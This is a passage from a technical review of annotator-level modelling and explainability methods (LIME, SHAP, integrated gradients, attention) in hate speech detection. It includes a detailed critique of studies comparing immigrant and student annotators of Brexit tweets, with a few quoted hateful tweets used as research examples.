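Despite the finding on sparsity, a few labels per annotator are not always enough. None of the 15 algorithms behind that finding fine-tunes a separate encoder for each annotator, which is the design that depends most on the number of labels. Mikulin's master's thesis, *Uncovering Annotator Dynamics in Hate Speech Detection*, provides an extreme case. After filtering, most of the 1,603 annotators had only 5 to 10 labels. An ensemble of separate models reached an F1 of 0.447, compared with 0.721 for one model trained on majority labels.

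Mikulin suspects that the models had too few labels to generalise. The training settings probably made this worse. With the batch size and number of passes the thesis lists, a model with ten labels would be updated only about 20 times, and the learning rate was 200 times smaller than the one Muhumuza and colleagues used. Many of these models probably hardly changed from their random initialisation, so explanations of them would reveal almost nothing about the annotators.

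### Comparing who agrees with whom

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Multi-Annotator Tendency Learning*, test whether models preserve the relationships between annotators. If A and B often agree and C usually differs from both, the models of A, B and C should show the same pattern. Their measure, the Difference of Inter-annotator Consistency (DIC), compares two tables. M contains Cohen's kappa for each pair of real annotators on the texts that both labelled, and M′ contains the kappas between the models' predictions for the same pairs and texts:

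DIC = ‖M − M′‖ / ‖M‖

The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A DIC of 0 means the models reproduce every kappa exactly. The invented example below has three annotators.

| | Real annotators | Fairly good model | Same label for everyone | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| B and C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
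| DIC | 0 | 0.18 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

The full table includes each pair twice and has three ones on the diagonal, because each annotator agrees perfectly with themselves. The norm of M is therefore √(3 + 2 × (0.36 + 0.01 + 0.04)) ≈ 1.95. For the fairly good model, the norm of the difference is √(2 × (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01)) ≈ 0.35. Dividing this by the norm of M gives 0.35 / 1.95 ≈ 0.18.

The published scores come from images and video, not text. Ten people judged street scenes on five qualities, and 13 people labelled emotions in video clips. D-LEMA is an older ensemble method. QuMAB, which Zhang's group also designed, gives each annotator a learned query, as QuMATL does.

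| | Random labels | Majority label for everyone | D-LEMA | QuMAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Healthiness | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Safety | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Liveliness | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Orderliness | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Emotions in video | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

For three of the five qualities of street scenes, D-LEMA did no better than predicting the majority label for every annotator. DIC can also distinguish models with similar accuracy. For safety, D-LEMA and another method, MaDL, predicted individual labels almost equally well, with accuracies of 0.47 and 0.46, but MaDL had the better DIC, at 0.29 compared with 0.36.

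These reference values do not carry over to hate speech. In the published data, random labels score worse than a shared majority label, while in the three-annotator example they score better. According to the formula, this order reverses when the average kappa between annotators falls below 0.5. The published scores suggest kappas of about 0.6, well above the 0.27 for GoEmotions and 0.46 for HateXplain. Researchers who use DIC on hate speech should therefore compute both baselines on their own data. For each pair of annotators, they also need enough texts that both labelled, which many crowdsourced datasets lack.

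A model can also have a low DIC and still make wrong predictions. If it predicted the opposite of every annotator's yes-or-no labels, all the kappas would stay the same, so its DIC would be 0 even though every prediction was wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using DIC alongside accuracy. They also propose a companion measure for explanations, Behavior Alignment Explainability.

### New texts and new people

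*PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025) scores predictions for each individual and separates annotators, who supply the training labels, from users, on whom the model is tested. In some versions of the test, the model also learns from a few labels by each user. In the stricter versions, none of the test texts appear in the training data, even with other people's labels.

The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa with and without information about the person. They put this information, either an ID alone or an ID with traits such as gender and nationality, in front of the text. The table gives the F1 score on new texts, averaged over users.

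| Dataset | No information about the person | Traits, no labels from the user | Traits and a few labels | ID and a few labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 0.538 | 0.527 | 0.534 | 0.518 |
| Brexit tweets | 0.519 | 0.524 | 0.512 | 0.484 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.642 | 0.640 | 0.641 | 0.643 |
| *Agreeing to Disagree* tweets | 0.591 | – | – | 0.597 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 0.311 | 0.391 | 0.407 | 0.424 |

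On the first four datasets, information about the person never raised the score by more than 0.006 and sometimes lowered it. This does not prove that the model ignored the information, since it could have improved predictions for some people and worsened them for others. But the predictions of such a model provide no evidence that differences between its explanations for two users come from the users. The column for traits without labels is relevant to generalising from annotator A to people like A. On three of the four datasets with traits, giving the model the traits of someone whose labels it had not been given barely changed the score or slightly lowered it.

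The chatbot conversations are the exception. The same 123 people rated all 350, so this dataset has far more labels per text than the others. Even there, the advantage depended on the conversations being new to the model. When Lo and colleagues let the training data include other people's ratings of the test conversations, the model without information about the person scored 0.448 and the model with IDs scored 0.446. Other people's ratings of a conversation were apparently then at least as useful as knowing who was rating it.

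## Extracting explanations and comparing them

Suppose the models of annotators A and B pass these checks. A's model labels the text "those people go home" hateful, B's model does not, and a researcher wants to know which words account for the difference. If the models are simple enough, the researcher can read the answer from their weights. The two invented models below are linear, meaning each adds up one weight per word and a bias.

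| | those | people | go | home | Bias | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −1.5 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −1.5 | −0.3 | 0.43 |

The score is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and the function σ converts it into the probability p. A score above 0 means a probability above one half. More than half of the gap between the two scores comes from "those".

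In a fine-tuned encoder, the effect of "go" depends on the words around it, so the model contains no such list of weights. An explainer produces a list anyway by simplifying the model. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, the three most common explainers for text classifiers, all return exactly the weights in the table if they explain the score and count an absent word as zero. On real encoders, their weights differ because each explainer simplifies the model differently.

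### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which approximates a complicated model with a linear one in the neighbourhood of a single text. For text, it works as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of the text, 5,000 in the standard software, by deleting random words.
2. Run the model on each copy and record its output.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks as more words are missing.
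4. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from the words that remain.

If zᵢ is 1 when word i is present in a copy z and 0 when it is absent, the linear model is g(z) = β₀ + Σ βᵢzᵢ, and LIME picks the coefficients that minimise

Σ_z π(z) (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D(z)² / 2ν²)

Here f(z) is the model's output, D(z) is the distance between the copy and the original, and ν is the width that sets how quickly the weights fall. The coefficient βᵢ is word i's attribution. To keep the explanation readable, LIME usually selects a fixed number of words and fits coefficients only for those.

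A linear fit cannot capture effects that depend on combinations of words. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is strongly non-linear even close to the text, there may be no faithful linear explanation. The width can also change the sign of a coefficient. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020), the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. The default is 0.25, but Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width. The coefficients also need not add up to the model's output, so some of the prediction may remain unexplained.

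### SHAP

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the words and the payoff is the model's output. Imagine adding the words to an empty text one at a time and noting how much each one changes the output when it arrives. The Shapley value of a word is its average change over all possible orders:

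φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ F∖{i}} [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all the words, S is a coalition (a subset of the words) without word i, and v(S) is the output when only the words in S are present. The factor with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S are added before word i. Four words have 24 orders and 16 coalitions, but 20 words have more than a million coalitions. For longer texts, SHAP therefore estimates the values from a sample. One version, Kernel SHAP, fits a linear model much as LIME does, but it weights the coalitions so that, if it uses all of them, the coefficients equal the Shapley values.

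The attributions add up to the difference between the output for the full text and the output with no words present. They also have a property that Lundberg and Lee call consistency, which is useful for comparing annotators. If adding a word raises A's score by at least as much as B's, whatever other words are present, the word's attribution for A is at least as large as for B. The reverse does not hold, because a larger attribution for A means only a larger effect on average over the coalitions, and B's model may respond more in some of them.

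Averaging hides how words combine. Suppose one model adds 1 to the score only if "go" and "home" both appear. "Go" gets the full point in the half of the orders where it arrives after "home", and nothing in the other half, so each word's attribution is 0.5. A model that adds 0.5 for each word separately gets the same attributions. An annotator who objects only to the phrase and one who objects to either word would therefore look identical on this text, and only another text, such as "go away", would separate them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the same function, the product of two inputs, to show how strongly the attributions depend on the starting point. If the comparison starts from a text that already contains "go", "home" gets the entire point.

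Researchers also have to decide what it means for a word to be absent. They can delete it, put a neutral symbol in its place, or average over words from other texts. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) stresses that these decisions lead to different Shapley values, even though the formula is unique. For a linear model whose inputs are independent of each other, Lundberg and Lee give the attribution as

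φⱼ = wⱼ (xⱼ − E[xⱼ])

where E[xⱼ] is the input's average in a set of background texts. Suppose that two annotators' models both give "home" a weight of 0.6, and that the researcher uses each annotator's own texts as background. If "home" appears in 10 percent of one annotator's texts and 40 percent of the other's, its attributions are 0.54 and 0.36. The two models treat the word identically, and the whole difference comes from which texts each person happened to label.

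### Integrated gradients

LIME and SHAP need only a model's outputs. Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), also needs access to its inner workings. A gradient gives the change in output for a tiny change in an input. Gradients at the text itself can mislead, because a model that is already certain may barely respond to small changes. The method therefore starts from a baseline x′, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and adds up the gradients along the way:

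IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

For text, x is the set of word vectors fed to the encoder, and the baseline x′ is usually all zeros. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′).

The points along the line are blends of word vectors and zeros that correspond to no real text, so the attributions partly reflect how the model behaves on inputs it was not trained on. The attributions also depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work in which most features' attributions had opposite signs under a zero baseline and an average baseline.

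Even with the same baseline, integrated gradients and SHAP can disagree for mathematical reasons. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and the point (1, 3) to be explained. Along the straight line from the baseline to that point, the first input is always the smaller, so integrated gradients assigns it the whole change of 1. SHAP assigns half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result "seems somewhat subjective".

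A word's vector has hundreds of components, each with its own attribution, and the researcher has to reduce these attributions to one number. Adding them up keeps the sign and preserves completeness. Taking the length of the attribution vector discards the sign, so a word that makes a text less hateful looks the same as one that makes it more hateful. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) used the length in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. In most of their tests, it was much better than multiplying gradients by inputs at identifying words whose removal changes the prediction. The sum is safer for comparing annotators, though, because using the length also rules out subtracting one explanation from another.

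### Attention weights

Encoders such as BERT build up the representation of a text by mixing information from different words, and attention weights determine the mix. In the simplest case, the model computes a relevance score eₜ for the vector hₜ of each word, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average:

αₜ = exp(eₜ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ), h = Σₜ αₜhₜ

The weight αₜ is an incomplete measure of the importance of word t, though it is convenient because the model has already calculated it. It has no sign, and it doesn't reflect what the vector hₜ contains or how the output layer uses it. By the later layers of an encoder, hₜ also carries information from other words.

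Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the attention weights of recurrent networks, an older type of encoder that reads words in sequence. Across their datasets, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients was only 0.08 to 0.47, compared with 0.48 to 0.84 for a simpler model that averages word vectors. In a negative film review, they moved the attention from "waste" to "was" without changing the prediction.

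Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that such results do not rule out attention as an explanation, and proposed four tests of when it can serve as one. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that one of these tests also found alternative weights, which suggests that attention is not always faithful. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) points out a weakness in experiments that alter the weights. A model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so changing only those weights produces a model that no training run would have produced. The paper still agrees that the weights influence the output only indirectly. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) argues from a mathematical analysis that gradients and LIME are more informative than attention weights.

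In a multi-task model, attention weights cannot show how annotators differ, because the encoder computes them before any annotator's head is applied. All annotators therefore have the same attention weights for a given text, however much their labels differ. The weights can differ only if annotators have separate encoders or adapters, or if the encoder receives information about the annotator.

### Comparing two lists of scores

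A comparison of two annotators should use the same explainer for both, because different explainers often give different explanations of the same model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, applied six explainers to a news text classifier. For most pairs of explainers, fewer than 10 percent of the top 11 words had the same rank in both explanations.

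Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives in Play*, found similar discrepancies in a model that learns from the distribution of annotators' labels. For an abusive message to a chatbot, LIME and integrated gradients both ranked an insult highest, but LIME ranked "abuse" next, while integrated gradients ranked "don't" and "have" next. They link the discrepancies to the subjectivity of the task, but the SHAP scores may differ simply because they explain a different output. The model had classified the message as abusive with a confidence of 0.55, but the SHAP plot shows an output of 0.036, which stands for "not abusive".

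The two models should also have the same design. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) shows that a linear model and a model built from decision trees can make identical predictions on test data and still get different SHAP values, because only the trees can represent combinations of features.

With the explainer and design fixed, researchers can compare the most important words. The Jaccard index divides the number of words that appear in both top lists by the number that appear in at least one:

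J = |T_A ∩ T_B| / |T_A ∪ T_B|

The top two words are "those" and "go" for A, and "go" and "home" for B. The two lists share one of three distinct words, so J is 0.33. Two random pairs from a four-word text would average 0.39, so a value that looks like partial agreement can be no better than chance. Zafar and colleagues compare the top 25 percent of words, so the list grows with the length of the text.

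Rank correlation uses all the words. Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between word i's two ranks and n is the number of words. "Those" is first for A and third for B, "go" is second and first, "home" is third and second, and "people" is last for both. The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4.

Neither measure accounts for how large the scores are. If a third annotator's weights were all half of A's, the top words and ranks would match A's perfectly, although this person reacts half as strongly to everything. Ranking words by absolute size, as Krishna and colleagues do for their top lists, also loses the sign. A word that raises A's score and lowers B's would then count as agreement, so they also define a measure that requires matching signs.

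Subtracting the scores word by word keeps both size and sign. For A and B, the differences are 0.7 for "those", 0.1 for "people", 0.3 for "go" and 0.2 for "home". They add up to 1.3, the gap between the scores of 1.0 and −0.3. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 24 of them said that raw values from different explainers are not comparable. This objection is weaker when all the values come from one explainer. *Shapley in Context* (2026) defends comparing the Shapley values of one word across two models, but shows that comparing different words across models does not work. A researcher can say that "those" counts for more with A than with B, but not that it counts for more with A than "go" does with B.

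Differences in attribution size can also reflect how many texts each annotator labelled. A head trained on few labels may still have small weights, which make its attributions small for every word. A's model may therefore seem more sensitive to every word than B's only because A labelled many more texts. Rank correlation does not have this problem, so it makes sense to report it alongside the differences.

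### Subtracting explanations and explaining the difference

For SHAP and integrated gradients, subtracting two explanations gives the same result as explaining the difference between the two models' outputs:

φᵢ(s_A) − φᵢ(s_B) = φᵢ(s_A − s_B)

Here s_A and s_B are the scores of the two models. For SHAP, this follows from the formula, which multiplies changes in the output by fixed factors and adds them up. If v_D(S) = v_A(S) − v_B(S) for every coalition S, then

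[v_A(S ∪ {i}) − v_A(S)] − [v_B(S ∪ {i}) − v_B(S)] = v_D(S ∪ {i}) − v_D(S)

and the factors are the same for both models. For integrated gradients, it follows because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, and the same is true of integrals. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property linearity.

The identity requires the same baseline, the same treatment of absent words and the same kind of output for both models. LIME nearly satisfies the identity. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that, with enough altered copies of the text, LIME's coefficients for the sum of two models are approximately the sums of its coefficients for each model. This no longer holds when LIME limits the number of words in an explanation, because it may keep different words for A and B.

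In a multi-task model, the difference between the scores of annotators a and b is

s_a(x) − s_b(x) = (w_a − w_b) · h(x) + (b_a − b_b)

A researcher can treat this as a single model and explain it directly. Since the biases don't depend on the text, they have no gradient and cancel out of every change that SHAP measures, so they contribute nothing to any word's attribution. The word differences add up to

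[s_a(x) − s_b(x)] − [s_a(x′) − s_b(x′)]

which is the gap between the scores for the text minus the gap that already exists at the baseline. In the linear example, the baseline is an empty text and both biases are −1.5, so the gap at the baseline is zero and the words account for all of the 1.3. In a real encoder, h(x′) is rarely zero, so the gap at the baseline combines the biases with the weights. It is still worth reporting, because no word-by-word comparison includes it.

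### A threshold that looks like a difference in words

Annotator C's model has the same word weights as A's but a bias of −2.7, so the weights in a text must add up to more before the model labels it hateful. The score for "those people go home" is 2.5 − 2.7 = −0.2, which gives a probability of 0.45. C's model therefore labels the text harmless, while A's labels it hateful. Every word has the same attribution in both models, so the Jaccard index and the rank correlation are 1 and every word difference is 0. Comparing only the labels would group C with B, whose probability is 0.43, even though C's attributions match A's.

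This result holds only when the researcher explains scores. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) notes that attributions are on the scale of whichever output is explained, log-odds or probability. The table shows the integrated gradients attributions for A and C on each scale, with an empty text as the baseline.

| | those | people | go | home | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
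| A and C, score | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| A, probability | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| C, probability | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

Completeness makes each model's entries sum to the change in its probability between the empty text and the full one, which is from 0.18 to 0.73 for A and from 0.06 to 0.45 for C. (C's entries fall 0.01 short of the total because of rounding.) The two models weigh the words identically, but the same words move C's probability less because σ is flatter far from one half, and C starts further away. A researcher who compared probabilities would wrongly conclude that every word matters more to A, with the largest gap for "those", when the difference comes entirely from the threshold.

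This mistake is easy to make because LIME explains probabilities by default. The ranks and shares do not change here ("those" accounts for 36 percent of the total for both annotators), so rank correlation would have avoided the false finding. Probabilities can also hide real differences. If two models give a text scores of 6 and 4, the probabilities are 0.998 and 0.982, and the words that cause the 2-point gap appear to make almost no difference.

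Explaining the score is therefore the better choice for comparing annotators, even though a probability is easier to interpret. If there are more than two labels, such as hateful, offensive and normal, the output to explain is the difference between two labels' scores. A single label's score can differ between two models with identical predictions, because softmax gives the same probabilities when the same amount is added to every label's score. Adding that amount doesn't change the difference between two scores. Sarpong and Commey include the choice of output in their checklist of what researchers should report. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether a difference in words might be due to a difference in threshold.

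### Pooling word lists over a corpus

The attributions for one text reveal little about an annotator, so researchers often average them over many texts. For each word, they can average the difference between the attributions from annotator A's model and annotator B's model over all the texts that contain it. They should use the same texts for both models, including texts that neither person labelled. Otherwise the averages may differ because A's texts were about immigration and B's were about football.

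Opposite effects can cancel out in an average. If "home" adds 0.4 to the score in "go home" and subtracts 0.4 in "happy to be home", its average effect is zero, the same as for a word that never affects the score. Averaging the absolute values shows that the word matters but not in which direction, so it helps to report both averages.

Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, give a detailed example from educational testing. Differential item functioning (DIF) occurs when students of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering a test question correctly. Maeda and Lu trained a model to predict from a question's wording which of two groups it favours, and explained the predictions with SHAP. They modelled the difference between the groups directly, rather than training a separate model for each group.

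To list the words that favour one group, Maeda and Lu dropped every attribution below 0.01, removed words with fewer than three remaining occurrences, and ranked the rest by average attribution. Some words on the lists, such as "summarize" and "multiplication", belonged to the school subjects the tests covered. Others, such as "a" and "for", seemed to be noise. Maeda and Lu warn that the attributions are correlational. If the phrase "read the following story" has a high score, one group may just be better at questions about stories, in which case removing the phrase would change nothing. Similarly, a high score for "home" in a hate speech model could reflect the subject of the texts in which an annotator saw the word.

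The cut-off also makes the lists look more clear-cut than the data. Suppose a word has an attribution of 0.02 in three texts and −0.02 in fifty others. The rule discards the fifty negative values, so the word appears on the list for the group it usually counts against. It also appears on the other group's list, which Maeda and Lu build the same way from the negative values. A researcher who pools explanations for annotators can avoid this by averaging all the values before ranking the words.

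## What comparisons of explanations have found

Few researchers have yet compared explanations between annotators or groups of annotators on real hate speech data. The clearest early case involves tweets about Brexit that Muslim immigrants and Western researchers had both labelled. In *Change My Mind*, Mastromattei, Basile and Zanzotto (2022) trained a model on each group's labels and subtracted one model's explanation from the other's. They concluded that the two groups called tweets hateful for different reasons.

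### Six annotators and 1,120 tweets

In *Whose Opinions Matter?*, Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2021) built the dataset to include the judgement of people targeted by hate speech. They collected about 5 million #Brexit tweets from June 2016, kept those with keywords such as "immigrant", "Muslim" or "deport", and drew 1,120 at random. Six volunteers labelled every tweet. Three were first- or second-generation immigrants and students from developing countries, all of Muslim background. The other three, whom Mastromattei and colleagues describe as PhD students, had a Western background. All six received the same guidelines, but Akhtar and colleagues mention experience in linguistic annotation only for the Western group, so the groups may have differed in more than culture.

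The two groups labelled differently. Cohen's kappa for hate speech was between 0.52 and 0.66 for pairs of immigrants, between 0.41 and 0.45 for pairs of students, and only 0.20 to 0.28 for mixed pairs. Akhtar and colleagues also computed a polarisation index, which is high when each group agrees internally and the groups disagree with each other. It averaged 0.14 for the division by background and at most 0.09 for any other division of the six annotators. Each group had only three members, so the result may not hold for other immigrants and students.

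The disagreement was also one-sided. On 62 tweets, each group was unanimous but the two groups gave opposite labels, and in all 62 cases the immigrants chose "hateful". Akhtar's doctoral thesis (2021), *Perspective-aware Models for Hate Speech Detection towards Vulnerable Communities*, reports that the immigrants labelled 20.5 percent of tweets hateful on average, while the average across all six annotators was 12.9 percent. The students' average must therefore have been about 5.3 percent.

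A difference in severity threshold would produce this pattern. Suppose all six people ranked the tweets identically from mildest to worst, but the immigrants had a lower threshold for calling a tweet hateful. The immigrants would then flag every tweet the students flagged, plus many milder ones. An immigrant and a student would agree on about 85 percent of tweets, compared with 76 percent by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.36. That is lower than the kappa within either group, even though the rankings are identical. The actual kappas between the groups are lower still, but the moderate agreement within each group suggests that some of the remaining difference comes from inconsistent labelling. A threshold doesn't explain everything, since two students and no immigrants called a tweet about deporting the politician Anna Soubry hateful. But it could explain much of the gap even if both groups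 ranked the tweets the same way.

### Subtracting one parse tree from another

Mastromattei and colleagues used KERMIT, a neural network that takes account of grammar. A separate program turns each tweet into a parse tree, whose leaves are the words and whose higher nodes stand for parts of speech, phrases and the whole sentence. One branch of KERMIT converts this tree into a vector of 4,000 numbers that represents its subtrees, and a second branch runs the text through BERT. An output layer combines the outputs of both branches and predicts the label. A visualiser then gives each node of the tree an activation value and colours the most active nodes.

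The two models receive the same tree for a given tweet, so their activations can be subtracted node by node. If v_S,j and v_I,j are the activations of subtree j in the students' and the immigrants' models, the "contrasting tree" for the students has the values

max(0, v_S,j − v_I,j)

and the one for the immigrants has the same values with the two models swapped. Each tree therefore contains only the nodes to which one model reacted more strongly than the other.

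Both models labelled the tweet "Time to kick Islam out of Britain" hateful. The immigrants' model was most active on the single words "kick", "Islam" and "Britain". The students' model was most active on the word "time", the node above it and a large subtree on the right of the sentence. The contrasting trees showed the same split between words and larger structures. Mastromattei and colleagues then examined more than 8,600 subtrees from several tweets. When both models predicted "hateful", the activated subtrees had an average depth of about 1 in the immigrants' model, meaning mostly single words, and 1.7 in the students' model.

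The subtraction is sensitive to the overall strength of the activations. Suppose three nodes have activations of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in the students' model, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 in the immigrants' model. Both models give the nodes the same relative importance, but the students' contrasting tree shows 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and the immigrants' tree is blank. In the example tweet, the subtrees were much more active in the students' model, so part of its contrasting tree may reflect strength alone. The trees also leave out BERT's contribution to the prediction, because they cover only the grammar branch.

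### Models that predicted no better than guessing

The trees are evidence about the annotators only if the models learned to predict the annotators' labels. Mastromattei and colleagues trained each model ten times with different random seeds and tested it on a fifth of the tweets, about 224. KERMIT's macro F1 averaged 0.49 on the students' labels and 0.47 on the immigrants' labels.

These scores are very low for labels this unbalanced. If a share p of the tweets is hateful, a program that always answers "not hateful" has an F1 of 2(1 − p) / (2 − p) for that label and 0 for the other, so its macro F1 is

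(1 − p) / (2 − p)

This comes to 0.49 when p is 5.3 percent and 0.44 when p is 20.5 percent. A program can also guess "hateful" at random for a share q of the tweets. Its F1 is then about 2pq / (p + q) for "hateful" and 2(1 − p)(1 − q) / (2 − p − q) for "not hateful". The last row of the table sets q to 15 percent for the students' labels and 42 percent for the immigrants', to match KERMIT's accuracy on each.

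| | Accuracy, students | Macro F1, students | Accuracy, immigrants | Macro F1, immigrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KERMIT, average and standard deviation | 0.81 ± 0.13 | 0.49 ± 0.04 | 0.55 ± 0.12 | 0.47 ± 0.05 |
| Always "not hateful" | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Random guessing | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

On average, both models performed like a program that ignores the tweet. The shares behind the last two rows come from individual labels, and a majority vote within each group would change them somewhat. Given how well each group's members agreed, the share after a vote must be about 2 to 7 percent for the students and 14 to 27 percent for the immigrants. Random guessing scores within 0.03 of KERMIT's macro F1 for any share in these ranges. KERMIT's score varied little between runs, so few of the ten versions can have been much better than the average.

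The immigrants' labels could be learned. Akhtar and colleagues had fine-tuned BERT on them and reached a macro F1 of 0.74, although on a different test portion. The short training is a likelier cause. With 896 training tweets, batches of 64 and three passes through the data, each KERMIT model received only 42 updates at a low learning rate, so the parts of the network that started from random weights probably changed little. The models' accuracy also depended heavily on the seed. Its standard deviation was 0.12 or 0.13, equivalent to nearly 30 of the 224 test tweets, although the training labels were the same in every run.

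Mastromattei and colleagues had ten models for each group, so they could have subtracted the trees of two models trained on the same group's labels. This would have shown how much the trees differ when the annotators stay the same. They report no such comparison and do not say which of the ten runs produced the published trees. The students' model concentrated on the word "time", but that word may have been important in only one run.

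### From the depth of a tree to a motive

Even if better models reproduced the difference in depth, it would be weak evidence of why anyone called a tweet hateful. Depth measures the size of the active subtree, not its content. A subtree for "kick Islam out of Britain" contains the words "kick" and "Islam", so a model that responds to the whole phrase may be detecting the same hostility as one that responds to the two words. Two annotators' models could differ in depth even if both people wanted to protect Muslims from abuse, or have the same depth even if the annotators' convictions were opposed.

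The balance of the labels offers a simpler explanation. The immigrants' labels supplied about 180 hateful tweets for training, and the students' fewer than 50. To make up for the imbalance between hateful and harmless tweets, training weighted each hateful tweet about 4 times as heavily as a harmless one in the immigrants' model and about 18 times as heavily in the students'. A model that learns from a few heavily weighted examples may easily pick up accidental features of their grammar, while one with more examples can find recurring words. Mastromattei and colleagues could have checked this by training the immigrants' model on a subset with as few hateful tweets as the students' data. They also don't report the spread for the two average depths, so readers can't tell whether 1 and 1.7 are far apart.

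Two further examples are tweets that only the immigrants' model labelled hateful. One is "Bloody foreigners causing a spike in racist hate crimes". This could be an attack on foreigners or a joke about people who blame foreigners for everything, even hate crimes against foreigners. Annotators with the same values might label it differently because only some noticed the sarcasm.

An earlier paper by Mastromattei, Zanzotto and others, *Syntax and prejudice* (2022), interprets the same kind of tree differently. It defines prejudice in a neural network as overuse of identity terms, meaning words for social groups. The team had hoped that a model based on grammar would rely less on such words. Their model, a variant of KERMIT, outperformed BERT on standard hate speech datasets, but its trees for new posts about Black Lives Matter and the 2020 US election showed that it had still learned prejudice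 from its training data. *Syntax and prejudice* thus treats a strong reaction to an identity term as a fault learned from a dataset, whereas *Change My Mind* treats a strong reaction to "Islam" as the annotators' motivation. Either interpretation may be right in a given case, but the tree doesn't show which.

The labels show that these two groups of three people judged the tweets differently, and the trees add almost nothing to this. The method may still be useful with models that predict well, several seeds per group and similar numbers of hateful examples.

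### Word lists for groups of annotators

A simpler approach skips the neural network and looks for words that go together with an annotator's labels. Basile proposed describing annotators' perspectives by such lists in 2021, and Fell, Akhtar and Basile developed the idea in the same year with word clouds, pictures in which the most important words are largest. Akhtar's thesis describes the method in detail. For each annotator and each word, it computes

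χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

The sum covers four cells, one for each combination of word (present or absent) and label (hateful or not). O is the number of tweets in a cell, and E is the number expected if the word and the label were unrelated. A high χ² means the annotator's label depends strongly on the word.

Akhtar then sorts the annotators into two clusters twice, first by how well their labels agree and then by how well they agree on which words matter. Akhtar leaves out anyone who changes cluster and lists the 20 most characteristic words for each remaining cluster. On the Brexit tweets, the immigrants' characteristic words concerned Muslims, invasion and terrorists. Both clusters associated words such as "islam", "kill" and "deport" with hate. Akhtar considers the students' own list mostly noise, and concludes that the immigrants were highly sensitive to Islamophobic content while the students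 had no distinctive perspective beyond the shared words.

But χ² also depends on how often a person uses the label. Suppose the word "jihad" appears in 20 of the 1,120 tweets. An immigrant labels 230 tweets hateful, including 12 of those 20. A student labels 60 hateful, including 3 of the 20. Both are nearly three times as likely to use the label when the word appears, yet χ² is 19 for the immigrant and 4 for the student. About one word in twenty reaches 4 by chance, so with several hundred words in the test, a student's top 20 could be mostly chance results. The students' list may therefore be noisy only because they labelled few tweets hateful.

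One student's labels grouped with those of the other students, with an agreement of 0.41 with one of them and 0.25 with one of the immigrants. But this student's important words agreed more with the same immigrant's (0.81) than with the other student's (0.66). The published averages imply that this student called only about 4 percent of the tweets hateful. These results would be consistent with someone who objected to much the same things as the immigrants but had a far higher severity threshold. The evidence is thin, since 4 percent is fewer than 50 tweets, but the procedure removed the one annotator who might have helped to separate threshold from content.

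Akhtar and colleagues also used their BERT classifiers to look for characteristic topics. The immigrants' and the students' classifiers disagreed on 40 of 168 test tweets, many of which mentioned a Muslim invasion, stolen jobs, deportation or terrorism. The researchers took this as a sign that the classifiers had picked up what divided the groups. However, the students' classifier had a macro-averaged recall of 0.52, barely above the 0.50 that a program gets by always giving the same answer, so it can hardly have detected any hateful tweets. In 39 of the 40 cases, only the immigrants' classifier had labelled the tweet hateful, so the topics show what that classifier flagged and very little about the students.

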